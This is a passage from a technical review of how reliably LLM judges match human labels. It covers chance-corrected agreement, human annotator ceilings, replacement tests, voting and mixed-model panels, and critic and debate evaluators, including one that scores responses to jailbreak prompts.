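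The other two benchmarks provide a test because their labels contain no ties. When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is one half, so kappa should equal 2 × (exact-match rate) − 1.

| Judge and benchmark | Exact match | Kappa expected with two equal labels | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, MT-Bench | 0.848 | 0.696 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, JudgeBench | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
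| Claude Opus 4.6, RewardBench | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.832 | 0.664 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 0.667 | 0.334 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.883 | 0.766 | 0.745 |

For all 21 judges, reported kappa is within 0.05 of the expected value on RewardBench and within 0.09 on JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, it is 0.19 to 0.25 below the expected value.

The size of the shortfall is also consistent from judge to judge. If no judge ever called a tie, the share of comparisons that people labelled as ties, calculated from each of the 21 pairs of figures, would be between 15% and 22%. The true share could be higher if the judges recognized some of the ties. Other evidence suggests that LLM judges seldom call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), which compared a GPT-4.1 judge with users of a public chatbot leaderboard, the judge called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons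 ties.

For a judge with an exact match of 0.85, chance correction for two labels accounts for about 15 percentage points of the nearly 40-point gap on MT-Bench, and the human ties account for most of the rest. The low kappa is a concern for a developer who needs the judge to recognize equally good answers, but it matters less to one who only needs the judge to pick the winner when people see a clear difference.

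### How well people agree with each other

Human labels are an imperfect standard, especially for preferences. Haldar and Hockenmaier found an accuracy of 0.827 between people on their 761 MT-Bench comparisons, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478.

| Compared with human labels | Accuracy | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.827 | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.719 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4 | 0.671 | 0.396 |
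| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.668 | 0.385 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.556 | 0.239 |

The accuracy column probably overstates human accuracy, because it measures agreement with the majority human vote, which may include the vote of the person being tested. If only two people labelled a comparison and disagreed, one of them would still match whichever label the researchers took as the majority. Two people who agree 65% of the time would then score about 83%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports a pairwise agreement of 66% and a kappa of 0.49 on a smaller set of MT-Bench comparisons, which fits this explanation. Measured by alpha, Qwen3-32B was only slightly behind a second person.

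Noisy labels also limit how high any judge can score. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and each person gives it with probability h, with independent errors. With ties left out, two people agree with probability h² + (1 − h)². Yagubyan cites 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench, a figure from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark. If that figure leaves out ties, h is about 0.89, so a judge that was always right would match a single person's label only about 89% of the time.

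If people's errors are random, a perfect judge's kappa (chance-corrected agreement) with one person is the square root of the kappa between two people. The kappa between people is 0.478, so a perfect judge would reach about 0.69, and a judge exactly as accurate as one person would reach 0.478. Four of the judges in the study by Norman and colleagues scored slightly above 0.478, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest at 0.511. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different subsets of MT-Bench and slightly different statistics, but it suggests that the best judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

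Label noise also makes judges look more similar in accuracy. With h at 0.89, a judge that was right on 87% of comparisons would match people on 79%, and one that was right on 94% would match them on 85%. This may be one reason why the judges' scores were much closer together on MT-Bench than on JudgeBench, though JudgeBench is also harder.

The ceiling assumes that judges' errors are unrelated to people's. A judge that shares people's biases, such as a preference for long answers, can match their labels more often than a judge that is always right.

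A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. On SummEval, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that experts agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.798 on consistency with the article but only 0.398 on relevance. Crowdworkers agreed with each other at 0.48 to 0.51 on every criterion, but alpha between experts and crowdworkers never exceeded 0.247, so a judge could hardly agree well with both groups.

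### Two repeatable judges that differ from people

Disagreement among people cannot explain every case where a judge agrees poorly with them. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a September 2026 study, tested two small judges that ran on the researcher's own machine. The judges marked 300 responses to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people marked the same responses, and the average correlation between two people's marks was 0.967.

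| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with people | Average error | Average excess over human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points | 9.5 points |

Llama's leniency accounts for much of its average error, but subtracting 23 points from each of its scores would leave the correlation at 0.275. The judges also differed by subject. On mathematics, Qwen's correlation with people was 0.506 and Llama's was 0.026.

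The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with human ratings (0.275 and 0.340). If the judges had only agreement with people in common, their correlation would have been about 0.09, the product of those two figures. They must therefore have responded to some of the same features that people did not reward. Length was not the main one, since controlling for it barely changed the judges' correlations with people.

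The nine people in the study agreed unusually closely for open-ended answers. By comparison, three experts who scored summaries for SummEval had an average correlation of 0.74, according to Calderon and colleagues. The study's responses came from GPT-2, a very small and old model, so the results may not apply to judges of current models' answers.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

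Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to decide whether a judge is good enough to use in place of a person, which an agreement figure does not settle. The test compares the judge with each human annotator in turn. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

The researcher sets one annotator aside and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that annotator agrees more with the remaining annotators. If they tie, both get credit. For example, if the judge does better on 15 of 100 items, the annotator does better on 20, and they tie on 65, the judge gets credit for 80% of items and the annotator for 85%.

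The test then allows the judge a margin because it is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A t-test checks whether the person's lead, here 0.05, is significantly smaller than the margin. In this example, the p-value is about 0.007 with a margin of 0.2, so the judge counts as beating this annotator. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.2, so it does not. The researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

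A judge can therefore "beat" a person while being slightly worse. It may also fail only because there is too little data, so a failure doesn't prove that the judge is worse.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets. Nearly all passed on identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on MT-Bench. GPT-4o agreed with the majority label there on 68% of comparisons but beat none of the three annotators. The MT-Bench data had only about two labels per comparison, so removing one annotator usually left only one other to compare against, which makes the outcome noisy and passing harder. On SummEval, no model passed with plain instructions, but two did when the prompt included four worked examples.

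The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in large datasets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. Their method repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the data rule out a loss of agreement larger than this margin:

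margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

If people have an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so alpha with the judge included must be reliably above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) if each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. No model passed on a dataset about persuasion or one about loneliness, so a judge that does well on other tasks still needs to be tested on the task at hand.

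One image dataset came with correct labels, so the test itself could be checked against accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test stops being useful when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha among people fell below 0.1, because replacing one nearly random label with another barely lowers agreement. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that any test relying on human labels is limited by biases that judges and people share.

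### Item response theory

Replacement tests do not explain why a judge fails. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing that separates the quality of an answer from the way a judge uses its scale. In their model, the probability that an answer of quality q gets a score of at least k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (q − b_k)))

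The threshold b_k is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. The discrimination a describes how sharply that chance rises with quality around the threshold. If a is 2 and the thresholds for scores of 4 and 5 are 0.5 and 1.5, an answer of quality 1 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4 and a 27% chance of scoring 5. A stricter judge has higher thresholds, and a judge that scores almost at random has a discrimination near zero.

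The first phase needs no human labels. The judge scores the same answers with the original prompt and with three slightly altered ones, which contain typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each prompt gets its own thresholds and discrimination, but an answer's quality stays the same across all four. Choi, Park and colleagues then calculate two figures:

- Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of quality among answers with the same score varies from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of that spread should be less than 10% of its average.
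- Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the quality estimates that reflects differences between answers and not uncertainty in the estimates. It should be above 0.7.

Low reliability suggests the model is unsuitable as a judge for the task. If reliability is good but prompt consistency is poor, the problem is probably the prompt, which may be easier to fix.

Only judges that meet both thresholds are compared with people, using two measures. The first is the gap in estimated quality between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, divided by the same gap for human raters. The second is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the judge's distribution of quality estimates would have to shift to match the human one.

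Neither of these measures shows whether the judge and people favour the same answers. Suppose people rate answers 1 to 50 as good and 51 to 100 as bad, and the judge does the opposite. The two distributions would be identical, so the distance would be zero and the ratio would be one, even though the judge was wrong about every answer. Item response theory can help locate a fault in a judge, but a developer would still need to compare the judge's scores with human scores answer by answer.

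## Combining independent verdicts

A critic usually takes at least two extra model calls, one to write the criticism and one to reconsider the verdict. A developer could instead use those calls to collect more verdicts and take a majority or an average. This is easy to set up and needs no exchange of arguments, so it is the natural baseline to compare a critic against. How much combining verdicts helps depends mostly on whether they are wrong on the same items.

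### One judge, several votes

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the majority verdict from their three SummaC runs with the human labels. The last column of the table shows the result of the voting formula if errors are independent and equally likely on every summary.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
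| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% |

Taking the majority of three runs improved all three judges, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 the majority was more accurate than the best of the three runs. The more consistent judges achieved a smaller share of the possible gain. Llama, whose alpha between runs was only 0.33, achieved about half of it, while Qwen 3, with an alpha of 0.79, achieved about an eighth. Choosing a better model mattered more than voting, since one run of Qwen 3 was seven points more accurate than the majority of three DeepSeek-R1 runs.

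*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) reports much larger gains. The test had 1,753 questions, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the answer with the highest average score won.

| Judge | One run | Three runs | Eight runs | Cost of eight runs (one GPT-5.4 run = 1) |
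|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 74.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 65.4% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight runs of GPT-5.4 cost only five times as much as one, about $0.066 per question compared with $0.013, because the provider charges for the input once when a single request asks for several replies. Eight runs of the mini model were more accurate than one run of the full model and cost only slightly more.

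Much of this gain may come from breaking ties. Lail counts a tie as a wrong answer, and single whole-number scores often tie. With GPT-5.4, ties fell from 353 to 77 when the number of runs rose from one to eight. If these were all ties for first place, questions with a clear right winner rose by about 170, and those with a clear wrong winner rose from about 136 to 243. In the extreme case where every tie was between the right answer and one other, breaking ties by coin toss would have given 81.9% accuracy with one run and 83.7% with eight, so averaging would have added about two points instead of ten. A developer whose judge rarely ties should not expect a ten-point gain.

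Eight runs helped about twice as much at temperature 1 as at temperature zero, where they raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. Lail also added one sentence to the prompt about what matters for the type of question, such as whether the steps of a mathematical argument are correct. This raised single-run accuracy by 3.0 points and cost about 5% more. Combining the added sentence with eight runs raised accuracy to 83.6%.

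### How many votes make a verdict stable

Yagubyan estimated how many votes it takes to recover the majority verdict of all 50 runs. One vote matched it 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and 11 votes 95%. For the 14 most stable pairs, three votes were enough to reach 95%, but the other 15 pairs needed 15 votes to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

Close calls take many votes to settle because the majority in a small sample often differs from the judge's overall preference. If a judge picks A 55% of the time and B otherwise, it takes about 270 votes to have a 95% chance that the majority is A. The developer would then know only that the judge slightly prefers A, so calling the pair a tie may be more sensible.

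A verdict that matches a judge's long-run verdict can still be wrong. Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from the 50-run majority "incorrect", but the study had no correct answers to compare them with.

Lail's results also show that extra votes mostly reveal a judge's own preferences. One run of GPT-5.4 mini picked the same winner as eight runs of the full model on 65.1% of questions. Agreement rose to 77.5% with five runs but only to 78.7% with eight. On most of the remaining fifth, the two models appear to have different preferences, which more runs would not change.

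One way to save money may be to collect extra votes only where the first few disagree. Yagubyan recommends 5 to 10 votes for every pair and 20 to 50 for the unstable ones. Lail tested a related method, which gave more GPT-5.4 runs to answers whose scores from the mini model varied most. It reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost, making it less accurate and more expensive than running the mini model eight times on every answer. The variation in an answer's scores predicted errors poorly, as its correlation with whether the judge was right was only −0.13.

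Some developers only need steadier results. Scale AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, says in an undated post that its evaluation results changed by as much as 10% to 15% from one day to the next. It now combines three judges, each given a differently worded version of the same prompt, and reports at least 50% less variance. Three equally noisy, independent judges would cut the variance by 67%, so a 50% cut is consistent with a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. The post gives few details of the test and does not show that the steadier results were more accurate.

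### How strongly errors coincide

Yang and colleagues sampled each judge at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar and found error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 model had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

Voting probably did not cause even this small rise. The task is a choice between two answers, so a single-vote accuracy of 0.463 is worse than guessing, and taking the majority of independent votes would lower it further. The voting formula gives 0.445 for three votes and 0.431 for five. The increase from one vote to five is about eight of 419 comparisons, which could easily be chance.

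Across all the repeated-vote juries, predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of pairwise comparisons. The beta-binomial model, which allows for correlation, reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes, so the smaller errors show that the model fits those votes but not that it can predict the accuracy of a new jury. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

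Another way to express the problem is the effective number of votes, meaning how many independent votes would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here k is the number of actual votes. Five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.34 at a correlation of 0.68.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) applied the same idea to judges that predicted the results of A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product. The correlation between repeated votes was 0.34 to 0.51, so 16 votes were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. Splitting the 16 votes between two models or two prompts made no clear difference.

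### Panels of different models

Verga and colleagues popularized mixed panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller models from different families, hoping the models' individual biases would cancel out. Their panels did better than single large judges across six datasets. Later studies compared the panel with its best member, which is a harder test.

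*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies as judges on four test sets. Three of the sets were about inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. The correct label for each item in these three sets was the majority choice of 100 people. The fourth set came from RewardBench.

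| Test set | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel was clearly worse than its best member on three of the four sets. On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.39. At that level, even a panel with unlimited judges would count as only about 2.6 independent votes, and five judges already count as 1.96. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

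Using models from different companies helped little. On MNLI, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each one's error pattern, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges.

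Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous items, since the test sets deliberately include many on which people disagree. But ambiguity cannot explain all of them, because the nine judges still provided the equivalent of only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

A panel can still be a sensible choice for a developer with no labelled data. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, but identifying them required the correct labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, and the panel was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would be on average. This may also be why earlier work on panels was more encouraging.

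Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three inference tasks and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The panel reproduced the range of human opinion on each item as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Adding judges with the same average accuracy and correlation would barely raise these figures.

Choosing judges that differed from each other helped a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. This made the majority vote 0.10 to 1.10 points more accurate, because the strong models they removed had largely duplicated other judges.

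Different kinds of models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. Three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Panels that took the median verdict were never significantly more accurate than their best member.

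Panels may do slightly more for consistency than for accuracy. Feng and colleagues tested two three-model panels on SAGE. The stronger panel combined Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The weaker panel combined Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Panel and test set | Instability of best member | Instability of panel | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, easy | 0.072 | 0.067 | 7% |
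| Strong, hard | 0.250 | 0.245 | 2% |
| Weaker, easy | 0.133 | 0.116 | 13% |
| Weaker, hard | 0.415 | 0.400 | 4% |

The gains were smallest on the hard set, where judges most needed help. Having a judge write one rubric per question had reduced instability on that set by 16%. The weaker panel was also much less stable than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. These comparisons use a single judge as the baseline, so they don't show whether three votes from the best member would have done as well as the mixed panel.

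Panel averages also need a fair comparison with human ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that averaging five judges brought their ratings closer to human ones. The five-judge average seemed closer to the average of three people than one person's ratings were to another's. That comparison favours the panel, because an average of three people is less noisy than one person's rating. When the panel and a single person were both compared with the same two-person average, the panel lost its advantage on the more subjective criteria, where adding judges only brought the average closer to the error they shared.

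### Unanimous panels at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and uses 21 LLM evaluators to find bad replies. Each checks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or a mishandled sign of distress, and sends flagged replies to human analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed this system. A second LLM judge re-examined 140,000 flags from a six-month period and failed to confirm 94% of them.

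The company ran many of the evaluators up to five times on each reply and flagged the reply only if every run failed it. It also chose a judge model separately for each evaluator and softened the rubrics so that only a clear, serious failure counted.

Flagging a reply only when every run flags it reduces false flags but misses more real failures. Suppose one run wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and catches 90% of real failures, and errors are independent across runs.

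| Rule | Harmless replies flagged | Real failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 5% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three must fail it | 0.01% | 73% |
| All five must fail it | Below 0.001% | 59% |

A majority vote improves both rates in this example. Unanimity nearly eliminates false flags, but with five runs it misses four in ten real failures. Unanimity suits a system where real failures are rare and analysts have little time. Rohlfs and colleagues say it would not be appropriate for moderation that has to stop harmful replies before users see them. It adds few runs, because the evaluator stops as soon as one run passes the reply, and most replies pass on the first run.

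On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number that identified real failures rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, therefore rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The two precision figures are not strictly comparable, because the team checked the earlier flags with a mixture of fixed rules and human review but checked all the later ones by hand. It also chose the new settings using the same benchmark, so results on new cases could be worse.

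Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, but some of their records help to distinguish their effects. For three evaluators, they kept the rubric fixed and replaced a single run with a unanimous panel of three, which reduced flags by about 40% on average. If the same reduction applied to all 21 evaluators, about 2,400 flags would remain, and precision would be about 1% even if the panels kept all 24 real failures.

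The 40% figure also suggests that the judges repeated most of their false alarms. If their errors had been independent, requiring a panel of three to be unanimous would have removed nearly all the false alarms.

Five evaluators ended up with no panel. One checks whether the language is too difficult for the pupil's year group, and its flag rate fell from 11.28% to zero through changes to the rubric and model alone. The team's logs also suggest that the rubrics were the main cause of the improvement. Panels cannot explain the rise from 24 real failures to 43 either, because requiring more runs to agree can only reduce the expected number of flags. The extra failures must come from the new rubrics and models, or from the different checking methods.

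The team tested whether the stricter system missed serious problems by giving it 570 deliberately severe failures, and it caught all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. For most categories, the team kept a case only if several LLM judges had already agreed it was a failure, which favours a system that requires unanimous verdicts. Some evaluators had as few as 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 cases is compatible with a true catch rate of 73.5%. The set also contained no borderline failures, which a unanimity rule is most likely to miss.

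## Critics and debate tested against human labels

A majority vote counts verdicts without examining the reasons behind them. A critic or debate opponent can challenge those reasons, and so might correct errors that all the votes share. Since 2023, researchers have built many such evaluators and compared their verdicts with human labels.

### ChatEval

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first debate evaluators. Its agents run on the same model with the same instructions, except for a role description that gives each a different persona. By default, two agents take turns speaking, twice each, and read everything said so far before each turn. The system then takes a majority vote of their verdicts, or averages them if they are scores. The debate takes four model calls, compared with one for a single judge.

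In one published example, three agents compare two lists of tips for dealing with stress. Alice prefers the second list because it has more detail, Bob points out that the first is more concise, and Carol finds them equally good. The discussion ends in a tie, which matches the human verdict.

The main test had 80 questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an early open model. Three people compared the answers, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The table includes FairEval, an earlier method that has one judge write several scores with explanations, then averages the scores across both answer orders.

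| Evaluator | Accuracy with ChatGPT as judge | Accuracy with GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| FairEval | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| ChatEval, different roles | 60.0% | 63.8% |
| ChatEval, same role for both agents | 53.8% | Not reported |

With only 80 questions, these gains over a single judge amount to five questions for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4. Even if the debate corrected five of ChatGPT's verdicts and made no correct ones wrong, a standard paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. ChatEval beat FairEval by one question with each model. Chan and colleagues report accuracies of 60.0% and 62.5% for what appears to be the same three-agent setup, a difference as large as GPT-4's gain.

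The version with identical roles used as many calls as the full system but did no better than a single judge. Chan and colleagues conclude that different roles are essential. However, they ran the models at temperature zero, where two agents with the same prompt are unlikely to disagree. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the same number of independently sampled votes would have done. Letting the agents speak simultaneously lowered accuracy from 60% to 55%, and longer discussions brought no clear improvement.

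A second test used 360 replies from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations in which people rated each reply on several criteria. GPT-4's average Spearman rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.658 with a single judge to 0.684 with debate, and ChatGPT's rose from 0.544 to 0.552. With debate, GPT-4's correlation improved on how natural a reply sounded but fell from 0.774 to 0.722 on how well it used the supplied facts.

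ChatEval's headline gain on this test is 16.3%, and *When AIs Judge AIs*, a review by Yu (2025), puts the improvement at roughly 10% to 16% over single-agent prompting. Those figures compare ChatEval with G-Eval, a different single-judge method. ChatEval gained about 4% over its own single judge, so most of its advantage over G-Eval came from something other than debate.

### DEBATE and the devil's advocate

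Kim, Kim and Yoon (2024), in *DEBATE*, replaced the open discussion with a critic whose job is to attack the score. The system has a Scorer, a Critic and a Commander, which passes messages between them and keeps the history:

1. The Scorer gives a score and its reasons.
2. The Critic reads them and either objects or declares that there is no issue.
3. If the Critic objects, the Scorer reads the objection and gives a new score.
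4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the Critic has no objection or the debate reaches its limit. The Scorer's latest score is final.

With a limit of four rounds, this can take nine calls, plus any by the Commander. The Critic has instructions to play devil's advocate and "criticize the score as much as possible." Since its target is the score, it can also argue for a higher one. In one example, people gave a summary 5 out of 5 for fluency, but the Scorer gave it 1 because of lowercase names and a stray space. The Critic argued that these were minor errors in a readable text, and the score rose to 5. With a neutral critic, it rose only to 2.

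The neutral critic is the study's most useful control. It works in the same system, but its only instruction is to say whether the score seems accurate. The table shows average Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Evaluator | SummEval, GPT-3.5 | SummEval, GPT-4 | Topical-Chat, GPT-3.5 | Topical-Chat, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval (single judge) | 0.387 | 0.533 | 0.394 | 0.623 |
| ChatEval | Not reported | 0.528 | Not reported | 0.653 |
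| Neutral critic | 0.350 | 0.507 | 0.363 | 0.649 |
| Devil's advocate | 0.472 | 0.597 | 0.452 | 0.729 |

The neutral critic did worse than the single judge in three of the four comparisons, while the devil's advocate did best in all four. Tests with milder instructions also showed that agreement with people improved as the criticism got stronger. The exact wording mattered less, since a longer, more elaborate devil's advocate prompt raised the SummEval average only from 0.597 to 0.601.

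Some of the devil's advocate's advantage may come from extra rounds of discussion. A neutral critic can end the discussion by accepting the score, while one told to criticize as much as possible probably prolongs it. Agreement with people rose with the number of rounds up to four, then dipped slightly at five. Kim and colleagues did not compare the devil's advocate setup with a single judge that had the same number of calls.

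Correlation with human scores also doesn't show whether an evaluator is harsher than people. People gave the lowest fluency score, 1, to 0.6% of the summaries, but DEBATE gave it to 7.7%. DEBATE was also several times as likely as people to give the lowest score for relevance. This matters little for ranking summaries, but a developer who rejected every summary with a score of 1 would reject far too many.

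In *CourtEval*, Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar (2025) added a defender that answers the critic before the judge reconsiders. With GPT-4o, they report an average correlation on SummEval of 0.621, compared with 0.592 for DEBATE and 0.517 for G-Eval. They report that the method takes about 12 times as long to run as a single judge and costs about $0.038 per score.

Those gains need an independent check. In the Topical-Chat results with Gemini, CourtEval's correlation is exactly 0.010 higher than DEBATE's on all four criteria, under both of the paper's correlation measures. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to differ by the same amount eight times.

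### Debate beside simpler methods

The inventors of an evaluation method usually test it on a few models with prompts they have tuned. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods on 25 open models, using 1,030 pairwise comparisons with human labels from four datasets. The models judged every pair in both orders. In the paper's version of debate, one model takes turns speaking in several roles, such as scientist, critic and writer, for one or two rounds.

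The table shows some of the methods. Its last column takes the most accurate model for each dataset and averages the four results.

| Method | Average of 25 models | Best model for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse each answer alone, then compare | 67.9% | 85.8% |
| Write criteria and a reference answer first | 67.6% | 86.9% |
| Judge both orders, then resolve any conflict | 66.8% | 86.5% |
| Majority of nine reasoned verdicts | 66.2% | 86.1% |
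| Plain prompt | 66.2% | 84.8% |
| Debate, one round | 62.4% | 82.7% |
| Debate, two rounds | 62.3% | 84.1% |

On average, debate ranked 13th and 14th of the 15 methods, about four points below a plain prompt that asks for the better answer without reasoning. Debate used more compute than the plain prompt, so a baseline with equal compute would not have made debate look better.

The size of the loss depended on the model. With the best model for each dataset, two rounds of debate came within 0.7 points of the plain prompt and ranked 11th, while one round ranked 13th. This suggests that debate hurts strong models less, though it still did not help them on average. The loss also varied by dataset. On the harder of the two LLMBar datasets, debate matched the plain prompt at about 54%, which is close to guessing. On each of the other three, it scored four to seven points lower than the plain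 prompt.

The third method in the table is close to a critic. When a model gives conflicting verdicts in the two orders, it reads both arguments and makes a final decision. This was 1.2 points more accurate than asking for one reasoned verdict, perhaps because the model reconsiders only when there is evidence of a mistake.

As with voting, the choice of model affected accuracy far more than the choice of method. Average accuracy ranged from 50% to 84% across the models, but only from 61% to 68% across the methods. A developer with money for extra calls should therefore first check whether the same money would pay for a more accurate model.

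Liu and colleagues wrote their own debate prompts and did not test a devil's advocate that attacks an existing score, so their results do not directly contradict the gains that Kim and colleagues found. The results are still evidence against the claim that role-based debate generally improves evaluation.

### A critic and a defender for safety judgments

Debate did much better in a specialized safety test. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built an evaluator for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They tested it on 11,100 human-labelled responses to such prompts.

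The software first filters out obvious refusals, chooses five safety concerns relevant to the case and removes meaningless text from the response. A critic then argues that the response is unsafe, and a defender challenges the critic's claims. They continue for a set number of rounds but stop early if they agree or start repeating themselves. A judge then reads the exchange and gives a risk score from 1 to 10, which the software converts into a safe or unsafe verdict.

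This critic attacks the response before the judge gives a verdict, unlike the Critic in DEBATE, so there is no first verdict to anchor on. Two essay-scoring systems are set up similarly. In both, one agent argues for an essay's strengths, another argues for its weaknesses, and neither may give a score. In *MADRAG* (2026), only the judge sees example essays with known scores, to keep the other agents from anchoring on them. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), the agent arguing for weaknesses reads the other agent's argument before replying.

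Lin and colleagues varied the number of rounds, using Qwen3-14B for every role.

| Version | Kappa with human labels | Cost per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| One round | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| Two rounds | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| Three rounds | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| Four rounds | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| Five rounds | 0.722 | $4.66 |
| Three rounds, without choosing safety concerns | 0.724 | $3.84 |
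| No debate or preparation | 0.520 | $0.60 |

The first round provided about three-quarters of the gain. Costs rose slowly after that, probably because many debates stopped early. The decline after three rounds may be due to chance. If the responses were independent, each kappa would have a standard error of about 0.007, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because all the responses come from the same 100 harmful requests.

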